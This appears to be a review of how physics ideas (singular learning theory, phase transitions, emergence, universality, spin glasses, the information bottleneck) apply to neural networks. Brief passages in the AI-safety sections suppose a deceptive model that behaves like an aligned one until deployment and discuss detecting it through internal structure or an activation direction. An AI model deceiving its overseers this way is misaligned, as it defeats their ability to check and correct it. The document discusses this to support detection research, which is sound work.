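The coefficient is a single number, and researchers can learn little from it about which data a part of the network responds to. To study that, they borrowed susceptibility from physics, where it measures how much a material's magnetization changes in response to a weak magnetic field. Physicists can calculate it from the magnetization's random fluctuations, without applying the field.

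For a network, the equivalent of the field is a small change in the training data. Let φ be some property of the network, such as the extra loss caused by varying one attention head, and let ℓ be the loss on a particular example. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance over parameter settings sampled near the trained solution. If settings with a high φ also do badly on the example, giving that example more weight makes those settings less probable and so lowers φ.

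Garrett Baker and colleagues applied this method in 2025 to the 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland's group had studied. They computed 16 susceptibilities for each token, one for each attention head. The second-strongest pattern in these numbers picked out tokens that repeated an earlier sequence and linked them to the heads of the induction circuit. The researchers already knew about this circuit, so the result mainly showed that susceptibilities can recover a known structure.

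Wang and Murfet then reversed the calculation, using the susceptibilities to work out which data should produce a chosen change in the network, and retrained. With zero weight on the repeated sequences, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With four times the normal weight, they formed sooner, and the models often had three such heads instead of one or two. They trained only four models per setting. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, since a network that gets no training signal from repeated sequences is unlikely to learn about repetition.

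In a second, harder test, they trained transformers to decide whether a string of parentheses was properly nested, but removed from the training data every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting the two kinds of parentheses, and only its answers on the removed strings showed which method it had learned.

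Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities measured in both kinds of network to find training strings that should raise the coefficient of the nesting solution much more than that of the counting solution. These strings were nested correctly except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Measurements confirmed the effect on the coefficients. The researchers then trained 100 new networks with more of these strings, and all 100 learned to count. Average accuracy on the removed strings fell from 31 percent to 0.4 percent.

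The attempt to favor nesting was less successful. The added strings should have raised the coefficient of the counting solution, but they lowered the coefficients of both solutions, and the nesting coefficient fell more. Accuracy still rose to about 50 percent, so Wang and Murfet had predicted the direction correctly but not the mechanism. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes small changes.

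### Larger models

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used susceptibilities to correct a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma 2. Such models often give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. They estimated how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected the model's losses on a benchmark, then reweighted the comparisons and retrained the model. The correct answer is plainer than the wrong one in the benchmark's hard cases, and the wrong answer is plainer in its easy cases.

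| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Easy cases | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Whole benchmark | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| Second benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The model became less biased but no more accurate overall. The researchers had used the first benchmark to calculate the weights, so its hard cases were not an independent test. They had also consulted the second benchmark when choosing their settings.

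As a serious side effect, accuracy fell from 96 to 52 percent on easy cases where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. One advantage of a method that weights every example is that such causes can be found. The same weights also reduced the bias in the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

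Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, found that the coefficient was closely related to how far they could compress Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This supports using the coefficient as a measure of complexity, but does not connect it to any particular mechanism.

Ji and colleagues looked for such a connection in Pythia-1B. They removed parts of the network and measured the damage to identify 26 components that help the model match brackets. Then they measured the loss geometry around all 144 attention heads and other components at 154 points in training. At the end of training, ranking components by the estimated coefficient gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the damage from removal, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

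They also found that when the loss became more sharply curved around a component over time, that component usually became more important, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But a component's curvature correlated almost as well with the average importance of all components, at 0.50, so much of the agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model.

Their results also raise the question of whether the singular part of the theory matters in practice. At one of the temperatures they tested, the loss's departures from a parabola typically changed the estimate by about 0.03 percent, as long as the samples stayed where the model's predictions were unchanged. Ordinary curvature would therefore have given nearly the same answer under those conditions. The study covers one model and one artificial task, so other networks may differ.

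### The case for AI safety

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argues that developers mostly control a model through its data. They use similar methods on different data to train it to predict internet text, imitate helpful answers or satisfy human preferences. The data shape the internal structure a network learns, and this structure determines how it behaves on new inputs. Hoogland and his colleagues expect the geometry of the loss to reveal this structure, because the geometry depends on both the network's answers and how it computes them.

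The parentheses experiment is a small version of the safety problem, in which a deceptive model might behave exactly like an aligned one until deployment. A reliable measure of internal structure could distinguish the two before then, and researchers might then use susceptibilities to find which data would favor the aligned solution.

That would require much more than the experiment provided. Wang and Murfet had trained examples of both solutions, could check which was which, and knew what kind of input would separate them. Nobody has a confirmed pair of deceptive and aligned language models that behave identically in training. The bias in reward models is easier to work on because a benchmark can measure it directly.

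### Does the theory explain generalization?

Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks do well on new data. A low learning coefficient means that many nearby parameter settings fit almost equally well, but the function they compute need not be simple. Whether it is simple depends on how the network's design turns parameters into functions, and Watanabe's theorems apply to almost any design.

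His example was a 15-parameter model that computes polynomials. He claimed that the theory would prefer x⁴ to simpler functions in this model. An early reply doubted that the coefficients gave this result, and they do not. Each of the five powers of x contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not it appears in the polynomial, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial.

A smaller example does support him. The model f(x) = (1 + b³)x gives f(x) = x at b = 0 and f(x) = 0 at b = −1. The squared error grows as b⁶ near b = 0, so λ is 1/6 there. Near b = −1 it grows as (b + 1)², so λ is 1/2. Since a lower λ means a simpler function, f(x) = x is simpler than f(x) = 0 by this measure.

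Murfet accepted the general point and separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all, which he thought singular learning theory came close to answering. In classical theory, a model with d parameters trained on n examples has an excess loss on new data of about d/(2n). For Skalse's network with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 images of digits, that is 5, worse than the loss of 2.3 from guessing among the ten digits at random. For a Bayesian learner, singular learning theory replaces d/2 with λ, and a λ of 500 would reduce the excess to 0.01.

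The other question is why neural networks in particular reach such low values on natural data. Murfet agreed that the theory had no answer, and said some of its supporters had given readers the wrong impression. He thought its value lay in studying transitions and internal structure, and Skalse also expected it to help there.

Skalse's own explanation is that far more parameter settings give simple functions than complicated ones, so even a random search would tend to find a simple one. Foré replied in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that this is also a study of singular models and could count as part of singular learning theory. They disagree partly about what the name covers, but Skalse was right that the learning coefficient can explain networks' success only with an additional assumption about them.

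### Gradient descent and finite data

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to all parameter settings. Gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach the most probable region. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls its connection to stages of ordinary training a conjecture. The transition in the example above also happens as the number of data points grows, whereas a training run may reuse the same data many times.

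Skalse did not share this objection, because he thought experiments showed that gradient descent behaves much like random sampling among good solutions. Another participant disagreed, pointing to networks that memorize modular addition even though a general solution exists. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis. Their retraining experiments support it, but only on small tasks. When they changed the coefficients, ordinary training responded in the expected direction.

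Another problem is that the formula is exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob warns that for networks with many parameters, the error at realistic amounts of data could be enormous. The theory also requires the flat directions to be exactly flat. For example, a loss of w⁴ + 0.0001w² has an exact coefficient of 1/2, because the second term dominates very close to zero. But it dominates only where the loss is below about 10⁻⁸, so with fewer than about 100 million examples the model behaves as if its coefficient were 1/4. For a real network, a coefficient measured at the scale of its training data may therefore be more useful than the exact one.

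## What phase transition, emergence and universality mean in physics and in AI

AI researchers have borrowed terms from physics to describe neural networks. They use "phase transition" for a sudden change, "emergent" for an ability that only larger models have, and "universal" for a feature that many networks learn. In physics, phase transitions and universality have precise tests that a system can fail, while emergence is a looser idea. Some of the claims about networks have held up much better than others.

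### When a steep curve is a phase transition

A phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, so a steep curve from a single finite system is weak evidence of a phase transition. Physicists therefore measure an order parameter in systems of increasing size and check whether it changes more sharply in the larger ones.

Suppose N particles can form either of two phases, and let δ be the second phase's free-energy advantage per particle, divided by the temperature. The probability of finding the system in the second phase is

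1/(1 + e^(−Nδ))

With 10 particles, this rises from 10 to 90 percent as δ goes from −0.22 to 0.22. With 1,000 particles, the same rise happens between −0.0022 and 0.0022. With the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in a glass of water, no instrument could distinguish the rise from a jump.

This is a first-order transition, like boiling, in which the order parameter jumps and the two phases can exist side by side. In a continuous transition, such as iron losing its magnetism when heated, the order parameter shrinks to zero without a jump, and its fluctuations become very large near the transition. A change in a neural network need not be either kind. Huang and Deng compare the change from lazy to rich training to a phase transition, but note that whether it is sharp depends on the model.

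### Induction heads

An induction circuit, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, needs attention heads in two layers. The first head adds information to each token about the token before it. The second, the induction head, uses that information to find the token to copy and raises its probability. In the opening paragraph of the first *Harry Potter* book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, so a model with induction heads wrongly predicts "Dursley" the third time.

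In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tracked how these heads form in 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text without any change in its weights, by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

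Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models had neither the bump nor the heads, because induction heads need information from an earlier layer. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each head could use the preceding token directly, one-layer models also became good at in-context learning, and deeper models did so sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models was only a correlation, and for some it came from just 15 points in training.

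Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change and suggested that it might be like ice melting. They had good evidence of an abrupt change with a known mechanism, at least in small models. The change came at about the same point in models of many sizes. A physicist would also want to know whether it became sharper as the models grew, but fifteen snapshots are too few to measure that.

### Grokking as a first-order transition

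Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, named an order parameter and varied the size. They trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate a formula that depends on a single direction in the input and has a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and that direction. Its probability has the form

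P(Φ) ∝ e^(−d·S(Φ))

where d is the number of inputs and S does not grow with d. As in the two-phase example, a small difference in S becomes decisive when d is large.

With few examples or a lot of noise, S has a single minimum at Φ = 0, and the hidden units have no preference for the formula's direction. New minima near Φ = ±1 become equally deep when

n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN) ≈ 30.2

where n is the number of examples, N the number of hidden units, and σ² the strength of the noise during training. σₐ² is N times the average squared output weight that the network would have without any data. Beyond this point some units align with the direction while others still fluctuate around zero, like droplets in a vapor. This coexistence is why Rubin and colleagues call the transition first-order.

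Rubin and colleagues' smallest networks had 700 hidden units and 150 inputs, and were trained on 3,000 examples. At that size, the formula puts the transition at a noise strength of about 0.18. Trained networks began to learn the cubic part at about that value, and the change became sharper as the researchers scaled up the networks and data together. A network with a fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

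For modular addition, the original grokking task, the evidence is weaker. Rubin and colleagues solved their equations numerically instead of training networks, and added an unusual penalty on the weights to keep the equations solvable. They also used every possible sum as training data, which left no new examples to test on. In both cases they varied the noise and studied networks that had reached equilibrium. The theory therefore explains a sudden change in what a network represents, but not the long delay during training that made grokking famous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) applies the same picture to language models, for which nobody has derived it.

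In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues tested for size dependence in transformers trained on addition modulo a prime p, treating p as the system size. They varied the fraction of all possible sums included in the training data. Their order parameter, m, measures how strongly the network's internal representations concentrate in five main directions. The first round covered 13 primes and 10 fractions, with 50 random starts for each combination, or 6,500 training runs for addition alone.

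The change in m became steeper as p grew. Bi and colleagues also calculated a quantity that physicists use to locate transitions,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where the brackets mean an average over random starts. If there is a transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at nearly the same point. They crossed when the training data contained about 39 percent of the sums. In a second round with primes up to 397, they crossed at about 42 percent, and the spread between crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019. The variation between random starts also kept growing with p instead of leveling off, as it would if the change stayed smooth at any size.

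This is better evidence for a phase transition than a steep curve from one network, but it does not settle whether the transition is first-order. U became negative at the two largest primes, which hints at a first-order transition. But if two phases coexisted, the 50 runs should have split into two groups, and they did not. The largest prime was also only 7.5 times the smallest, and the network stayed the same size. With much larger primes, the network might be too small to represent the numbers.

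### Emergence in physics and in language models

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that the laws for single particles are not enough to work out how large collections of them behave. An ammonia molecule, for example, turns itself inside out some 30 billion times a second, so on average it has no preferred orientation. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws but contains more and heavier atoms, and it keeps its left-handed or right-handed form practically forever. Chemists therefore need the concept of handedness for sugar but not for ammonia. Emergence in this sense requires a new level of description but not a sudden change.

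Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, cite Anderson but use a narrower definition. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They also call the change a phase transition. Their examples include:

| Ability | Model | Parameters when it appeared |
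|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Solving math word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Answering MMLU questions better than chance | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

These thresholds are less fixed than a melting point. Chinchilla passed the MMLU threshold with 70 billion parameters because it had trained on more text. Failure at one size also didn't reliably predict failure at a larger one. GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word meanings, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. PaLM later succeeded with a broadly similar design, mainly because it was larger.

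### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens completely right with probability p^L. For an answer of 30 tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers completely right |
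|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 4.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent will most likely score zero on 100 questions and seem to lack the ability entirely.

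Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with GPT-3 models on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, depended on either exact match or multiple choice, two scores that give no credit for a near miss.

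Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the correct answer improved even in models whose scores were close to chance. They argued that this does not explain why the scores rise when they do, or help predict the model size at which they will rise. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that some jumps, including those in modular arithmetic and in translation from the phonetic alphabet, still appear under other scores. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the choice of score depends on what counts as mastering a task. For example, a computer program with one wrong token may not run.

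A different reply is that a model's abilities depend on its loss rather than its size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 tests, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and math word problems in both languages, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

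For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous scores. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which measures squared error in the predicted probabilities and is better when lower, was already improving before the threshold. They pointed out that the Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. A model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence has an average score of 1.5, while one that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75.

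These results show that the choice of score does not explain every threshold. But performance rose gradually after the threshold, without a jump. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters followed the same curve, whereas larger systems should change more sharply at a phase transition. The value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

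David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell set a stricter standard, closer to Anderson's, in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). In their view, emergence requires the system to develop a simpler internal organization, so that a few large-scale variables can stand in for many details, as pressure and density do for the molecules of a gas. A jump in a score or an observer's surprise is not enough. By this standard, the circles in networks trained on modular addition are better candidates for emergence than a sudden rise in a test score, because researchers can use them to explain the network's answers without tracking every weight.

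### Forecasting dangerous abilities

The dispute matters for safety because developers want to know, before they build a larger model, whether it will be able to do something dangerous. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, Schaeffer thought his result might end the concern about abilities that appear unpredictably.

That would follow only if developers can find a score that improves smoothly and know how it relates to the harm. Suppose a cyberattack requires 30 steps in a row, and a model's success rate per step rises from 0.80 to 0.85 in one generation. A test that records only complete attacks would show a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 percent, which is easy to overlook, while a test that counts completed steps would show steady progress. If the per-step rate kept rising at the same pace for two more generations, the model would complete about a fifth of its attacks.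 The per-step test gives an earlier warning, but the success rate for complete attacks still rises quickly.

The forecast also assumes that failures are independent. If the model fails because it lacks one skill, a new model that acquires it could improve much faster than the table suggests. And if Du and colleagues are right about thresholds, models above the critical loss show no trend on some tasks, even under a score that gives partial credit. Developers would then have to predict the threshold, and so far researchers have found thresholds only by training models that crossed them.

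### Universality

Universality in physics means that different materials share the same numerical exponents. Water, for example, shares an exponent of about 0.33 with magnets whose spins point only up or down. The exponent is about 0.37 for magnets whose spins can point in any direction, and exactly 1/8 for a flat grid of up-or-down spins. The renormalization group explains which differences between materials change the exponent. Bi and colleagues could not measure such exponents reliably in their networks, so they left open whether addition, subtraction and multiplication belong to the same universality class.

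In interpretability, universality usually means that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed this in *Zoom In* (2020) and described it as speculative. They had found similar detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse textures in several image-recognition networks. Edges and curves are useful for almost any task with photographs, so shared detectors for them do not show that networks will also share more abstract features.

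Later studies measured how much networks have in common. Even the small networks in *A Toy Model of Universality*, by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, shared only a general kind of algorithm, not its components. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random initialization. Across 100 million tokens of text, only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. These neurons were often easy to interpret. Some, for example, responded to a particular letter or to a position in the text.

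The figure may be low partly because it comes from comparing individual neurons. If features overlap in superposition, two networks could store the same features in different combinations of neurons. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing which inputs each network represents as similar. Minyoung Huh and colleagues did this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposes that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

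To compare a language model with an image model, Huh and colleagues used about 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the 10 other pictures that the image model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with the language model, then measured the average share of neighbors that the two lists had in common. This score rose as language models improved, but the best was only about 0.16, or 1.6 neighbors out of 10. The agreement was small but well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a genuine difference.

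In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that whether models appear to converge depends on the similarity measure. Some measures give wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match is also higher by chance. The researchers estimated this chance level by shuffling how inputs were matched between models, then corrected the scores for it. After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare overall geometry. Different models still placed the same inputs near each other, but the distances between those inputs did not match.

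Simon and colleagues list shared representations as deep learning's counterpart to critical phenomena. Physicists can measure an exponent in one magnet and rely on it for another in the same universality class. The comparison with deep learning is still loose, because no theory predicts which differences between networks should affect their features.

Interpretability researchers cannot yet do the same with a feature, which matters because AI companies often replace their models. Suppose a safety team has found a direction in one model's activations that indicates deception. Even if the next model groups the same examples together, it may separate honest from deceptive answers along a different direction, or along several. The team would have to search again and test what it finds on examples where it already knows which answers are deceptive.

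## Physics analogies that failed or were overclaimed

Some ideas from physics became popular in deep learning before anyone had tested them thoroughly. Theorists compared a network's loss to the energy of a disordered magnet, its training to the gradual removal of useless information, and the randomness of its training steps to heat. A group that included several physicists designed a new kind of network around a theorem from the 1950s. Each idea led to something useful, but later tests contradicted its main claim or showed that it held much less widely than first claimed.

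### Loss surfaces as spin glasses

A spin glass is a magnet with random couplings, so some pairs of spins have lower energy when they agree and others when they differ. Usually no arrangement satisfies every pair. If A should agree with B, B with C, and A should differ from C, at least one pair must be in its higher-energy state. A large spin glass can therefore have an enormous number of local energy minima, and it gets stuck in one of them if it cools quickly.

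A network's loss also has many local minima, yet large networks trained from different random starts usually perform about equally well. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, used spin glasses to explain why. They wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from the inputs to the output. An active path contributes its input value multiplied by the weights along it, and an inactive path contributes nothing. They then assumed that:

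- every path has its own independent random input, although in a real network all the paths from one pixel share its value
- every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input and the weights
- many weights are redundant, and a smaller set of distinct weights spread evenly over the network gives almost the same output
- the squares of the weights add up to a fixed number.

A network with 100 pixels and one layer of 500 hidden units has 50,000 paths to each output, so 50,000 independent random numbers take the place of 100 pixel values. Under these assumptions, and leaving out constants, the loss becomes

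L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ Xᵢⱼ…ₖ wᵢwⱼ…wₖ

where H is the number of layers of weights, Λ is the number of distinct weights, the X are independent random numbers, and each term multiplies H weights. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, whose spins can take any value as long as their squares add up to a fixed total.

Mathematicians had already calculated the average number of points where this energy has zero slope. For H = 3 and Λ = 1,000, it is about 10¹⁵⁰, and almost all the local minima have energies within about 1.5 percent of the lowest. Choromanska and colleagues concluded that training a large network is very unlikely to end in a bad minimum, and that finding the best one is infeasible and unnecessary.

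"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes on shrunken images of digits. The results became more consistent as the networks grew, as they did in simulated spin glasses. But these networks had only one hidden layer, and therefore two layers of weights (H = 2). A spherical spin glass with H = 2 has just two minima, which are equally deep. The experiment therefore supported the claim that larger networks train more reliably, but couldn't test the predicted band of minima.

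Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether other theorists could remove some of the assumptions behind the spin-glass model of neural networks, which had been called possibly unrealistic in the original paper a year earlier. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, dropped five of the seven listed assumptions and proved that every local minimum was a global one. But he still assumed that paths through the network switch on at random, independently of the input, which averages away the effect of ReLU and leaves a linear network. He also noticed that the training labels had disappeared from the spin-glass formula, so it gives the same loss landscape for correct labels as for random ones.

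In *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues suddenly cooled a simulated spin glass with three-way interactions, trained several kinds of neural network on images, and compared how the two systems changed over time. Both slowed down as the glass's energy and the networks' loss fell, which physicists call aging. The spin glass stayed trapped well above its lowest energy, while the networks reached a loss near zero and their weights kept drifting. When they cut one network from 10,000 hidden units to 10, its loss stayed higher and its weights moved much as a glass does. The analogy therefore worked best for small networks, although it was meant to explain large ones.

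Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, looked for the behavior of ordinary glass in about 10,000 networks. Particles in a cooling glass spend a long time trapped among their neighbors, and the time they take to rearrange eventually grows without limit. The networks showed neither effect, though they aged at low temperatures. In the spin glass, the barrier between a typical minimum and the lowest one also grows with the size of the system, but Huang and Deng review evidence that curved paths of almost constant low loss connect separately trained solutions of large networks.

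Bad minima do exist in some networks. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) studied ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network, and kept both the ReLUs and the labels in the calculation. With 17 hidden units in each network, training often stopped at one of a few distinct loss levels. Some hidden units pointed the wrong way, and the others had adjusted to compensate. Adding two hidden units removed most of these failures.

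The idea that larger networks have easier loss surfaces has survived, and *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) counts the spin-glass work among the first to suggest it. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), later theorists used spin-glass-like functions to study gradient descent without claiming that real networks are equivalent to them. The mistake mostly affected optimization theory, since a formula without labels was of little use to interpretability or safety researchers.

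### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist who had trained in physics, proposed that a good hidden layer keeps what its input reveals about the answer and discards everything else. A photograph may contain millions of bits, but a label of "cat" or "dog" needs only one. In symbols, the layer T should minimize

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where X is the input and Y the label. The mutual information I measures how many bits one variable reveals about another, and β sets how much the label matters relative to compression.

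In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information each layer held about the input and the label during training, using small networks with tanh units and 4,096 possible inputs. They reported a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, and a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They attributed the compression to the noise of stochastic gradient descent and believed it was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting.

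Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's result depended on how they measured information. A network without internal noise almost always gives each of the 4,096 inputs a different set of activations, so a hidden layer contains all 12 bits about the input throughout training. To get a measurement that could change during training, they divided each unit's output range into 30 bins and treated all values in a bin as identical.

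Growing weights can look like compression when information is measured by sorting a unit's outputs into bins. Suppose two inputs give a tanh unit totals of 0.5 and 1, so its outputs are 0.46 and 0.76, which fall in different bins. If training makes the weights five times larger, the totals become 2.5 and 5 and the outputs 0.987 and 0.9999. Both outputs are now in the top bin, so the measured information falls even though they still differ.

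Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested the claim that networks do well on new data because sampling noise makes them compress information late in training. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, the compression phase mostly disappeared. Some networks did well on new data without compressing, and others compressed but did badly. Tanh networks compressed as before when the researchers computed each step from all the training data, which removes the sampling noise, so the noise was not the cause. Networks did discard information irrelevant to the task, but they did so during fitting instead of in a later phase.

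Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied in the paper's public review forum that Saxe's group had estimated the information badly, and that ReLU networks also compress when measured properly. Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues partly confirmed this in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They adjusted the bins to each network's activity and found compression without saturation. However, the compression varied widely between random initializations, and only compression in the last layer was related to performance on new data.

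Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues addressed the measurement problem in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They added a little noise to every unit, which makes the mutual information meaningful, and developed a more reliable way to estimate it. Compression occurred when a layer's activations for inputs of the same class moved close together. The earlier binned measurements had been tracking this clustering, which also occurs in networks without added noise. However, their experiments did not support the idea that compression causes good performance on new data.

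The information bottleneck also remains useful as a training objective. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alexander Alemi and colleagues added noise to a layer and penalized the information that passed through it. Their method imposes compression, so it does not depend on the claim that ordinary training produces it.

The theory was a poor guide for interpretability. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the interpretation of a single neuron "practically meaningless," because so many different networks perform equally well. Most neurons do respond to several unrelated things, but researchers have still found features and circuits. Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible scrambling of a layer, so it cannot distinguish a feature with its own direction from the same information in an unreadable form. Interpretability researchers continued regardless, and most of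 the misdirected effort was in theory. The 2017 paper was influential, but Shwartz-Ziv's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, still listed it as unpublished in any peer-reviewed venue.

### Training noise as temperature

The comparison between training noise and heat starts with a short calculation. If one example's gradient has variance σ², the average over a batch of B examples has variance σ²/B. A step with learning rate η adds noise of variance η²σ²/B. If η measures the time that passes in each step, noise accumulates at a rate of ησ²/B. For a particle that rolls downhill while molecules strike it from all sides, the corresponding rate is 2T, in suitable units, so the effective temperature is

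T = ησ²/(2B)

Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the temperature unchanged. Developers call increasing the two in proportion the linear scaling rule, and they use it to spread training over more processors. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook raised the batch size from 256 to 8,192 images and the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2. They trained an image classifier in an hour on 256 processors, with an error of 23.7 percent, compared with 23.6 percent at the smaller batch size. But with batches of about 65,000 images, the error was about 34 percent.

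The temperature picture also predicts that raising the batch size has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Samuel Smith and colleagues confirmed this in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017), reaching the same accuracy with fewer steps. But neither result requires a temperature, and Goyal's group gave a simpler explanation. If the gradient hardly changes over k small steps, one step k times as long, computed from all the same examples, ends in nearly the same place.

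The ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, can act as a true temperature only if the gradient noise has the same strength in every direction and everywhere in parameter space. In a valley with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a single temperature would give both directions the same average energy. But in many networks the noise is stronger in steeper directions, and if it grows in proportion to curvature, the steep direction has 100 times as much energy as the shallow one. The noise also changes during training. If a network fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero and the noise vanishes.

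In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks* (2018), Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto found gradient noise concentrated in as little as 1 percent of the available directions. With such uneven noise, training favors the minima of a function different from the loss, and the weights tend to move in loops instead of settling into equilibrium. Kerr Winter and Janssen avoided stochastic gradient descent for a similar reason when they measured glassy motion, and instead added artificial noise with a known temperature.

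Supporters of the picture also argued that noise pushes networks out of sharp valleys into flat ones, and that flat solutions do better on new data. But flatness depends on how a network represents its function. For the network that outputs abx, with a loss of ½(ab − 6)², the steepest curvature is 13 at a = 2, b = 3 and 37 at a = 1, b = 6, although both settings compute 6x. Noise can help, but it is not essential. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained image classifiers without sampling noise and nearly matched the usual accuracy after adding an explicit penalty.

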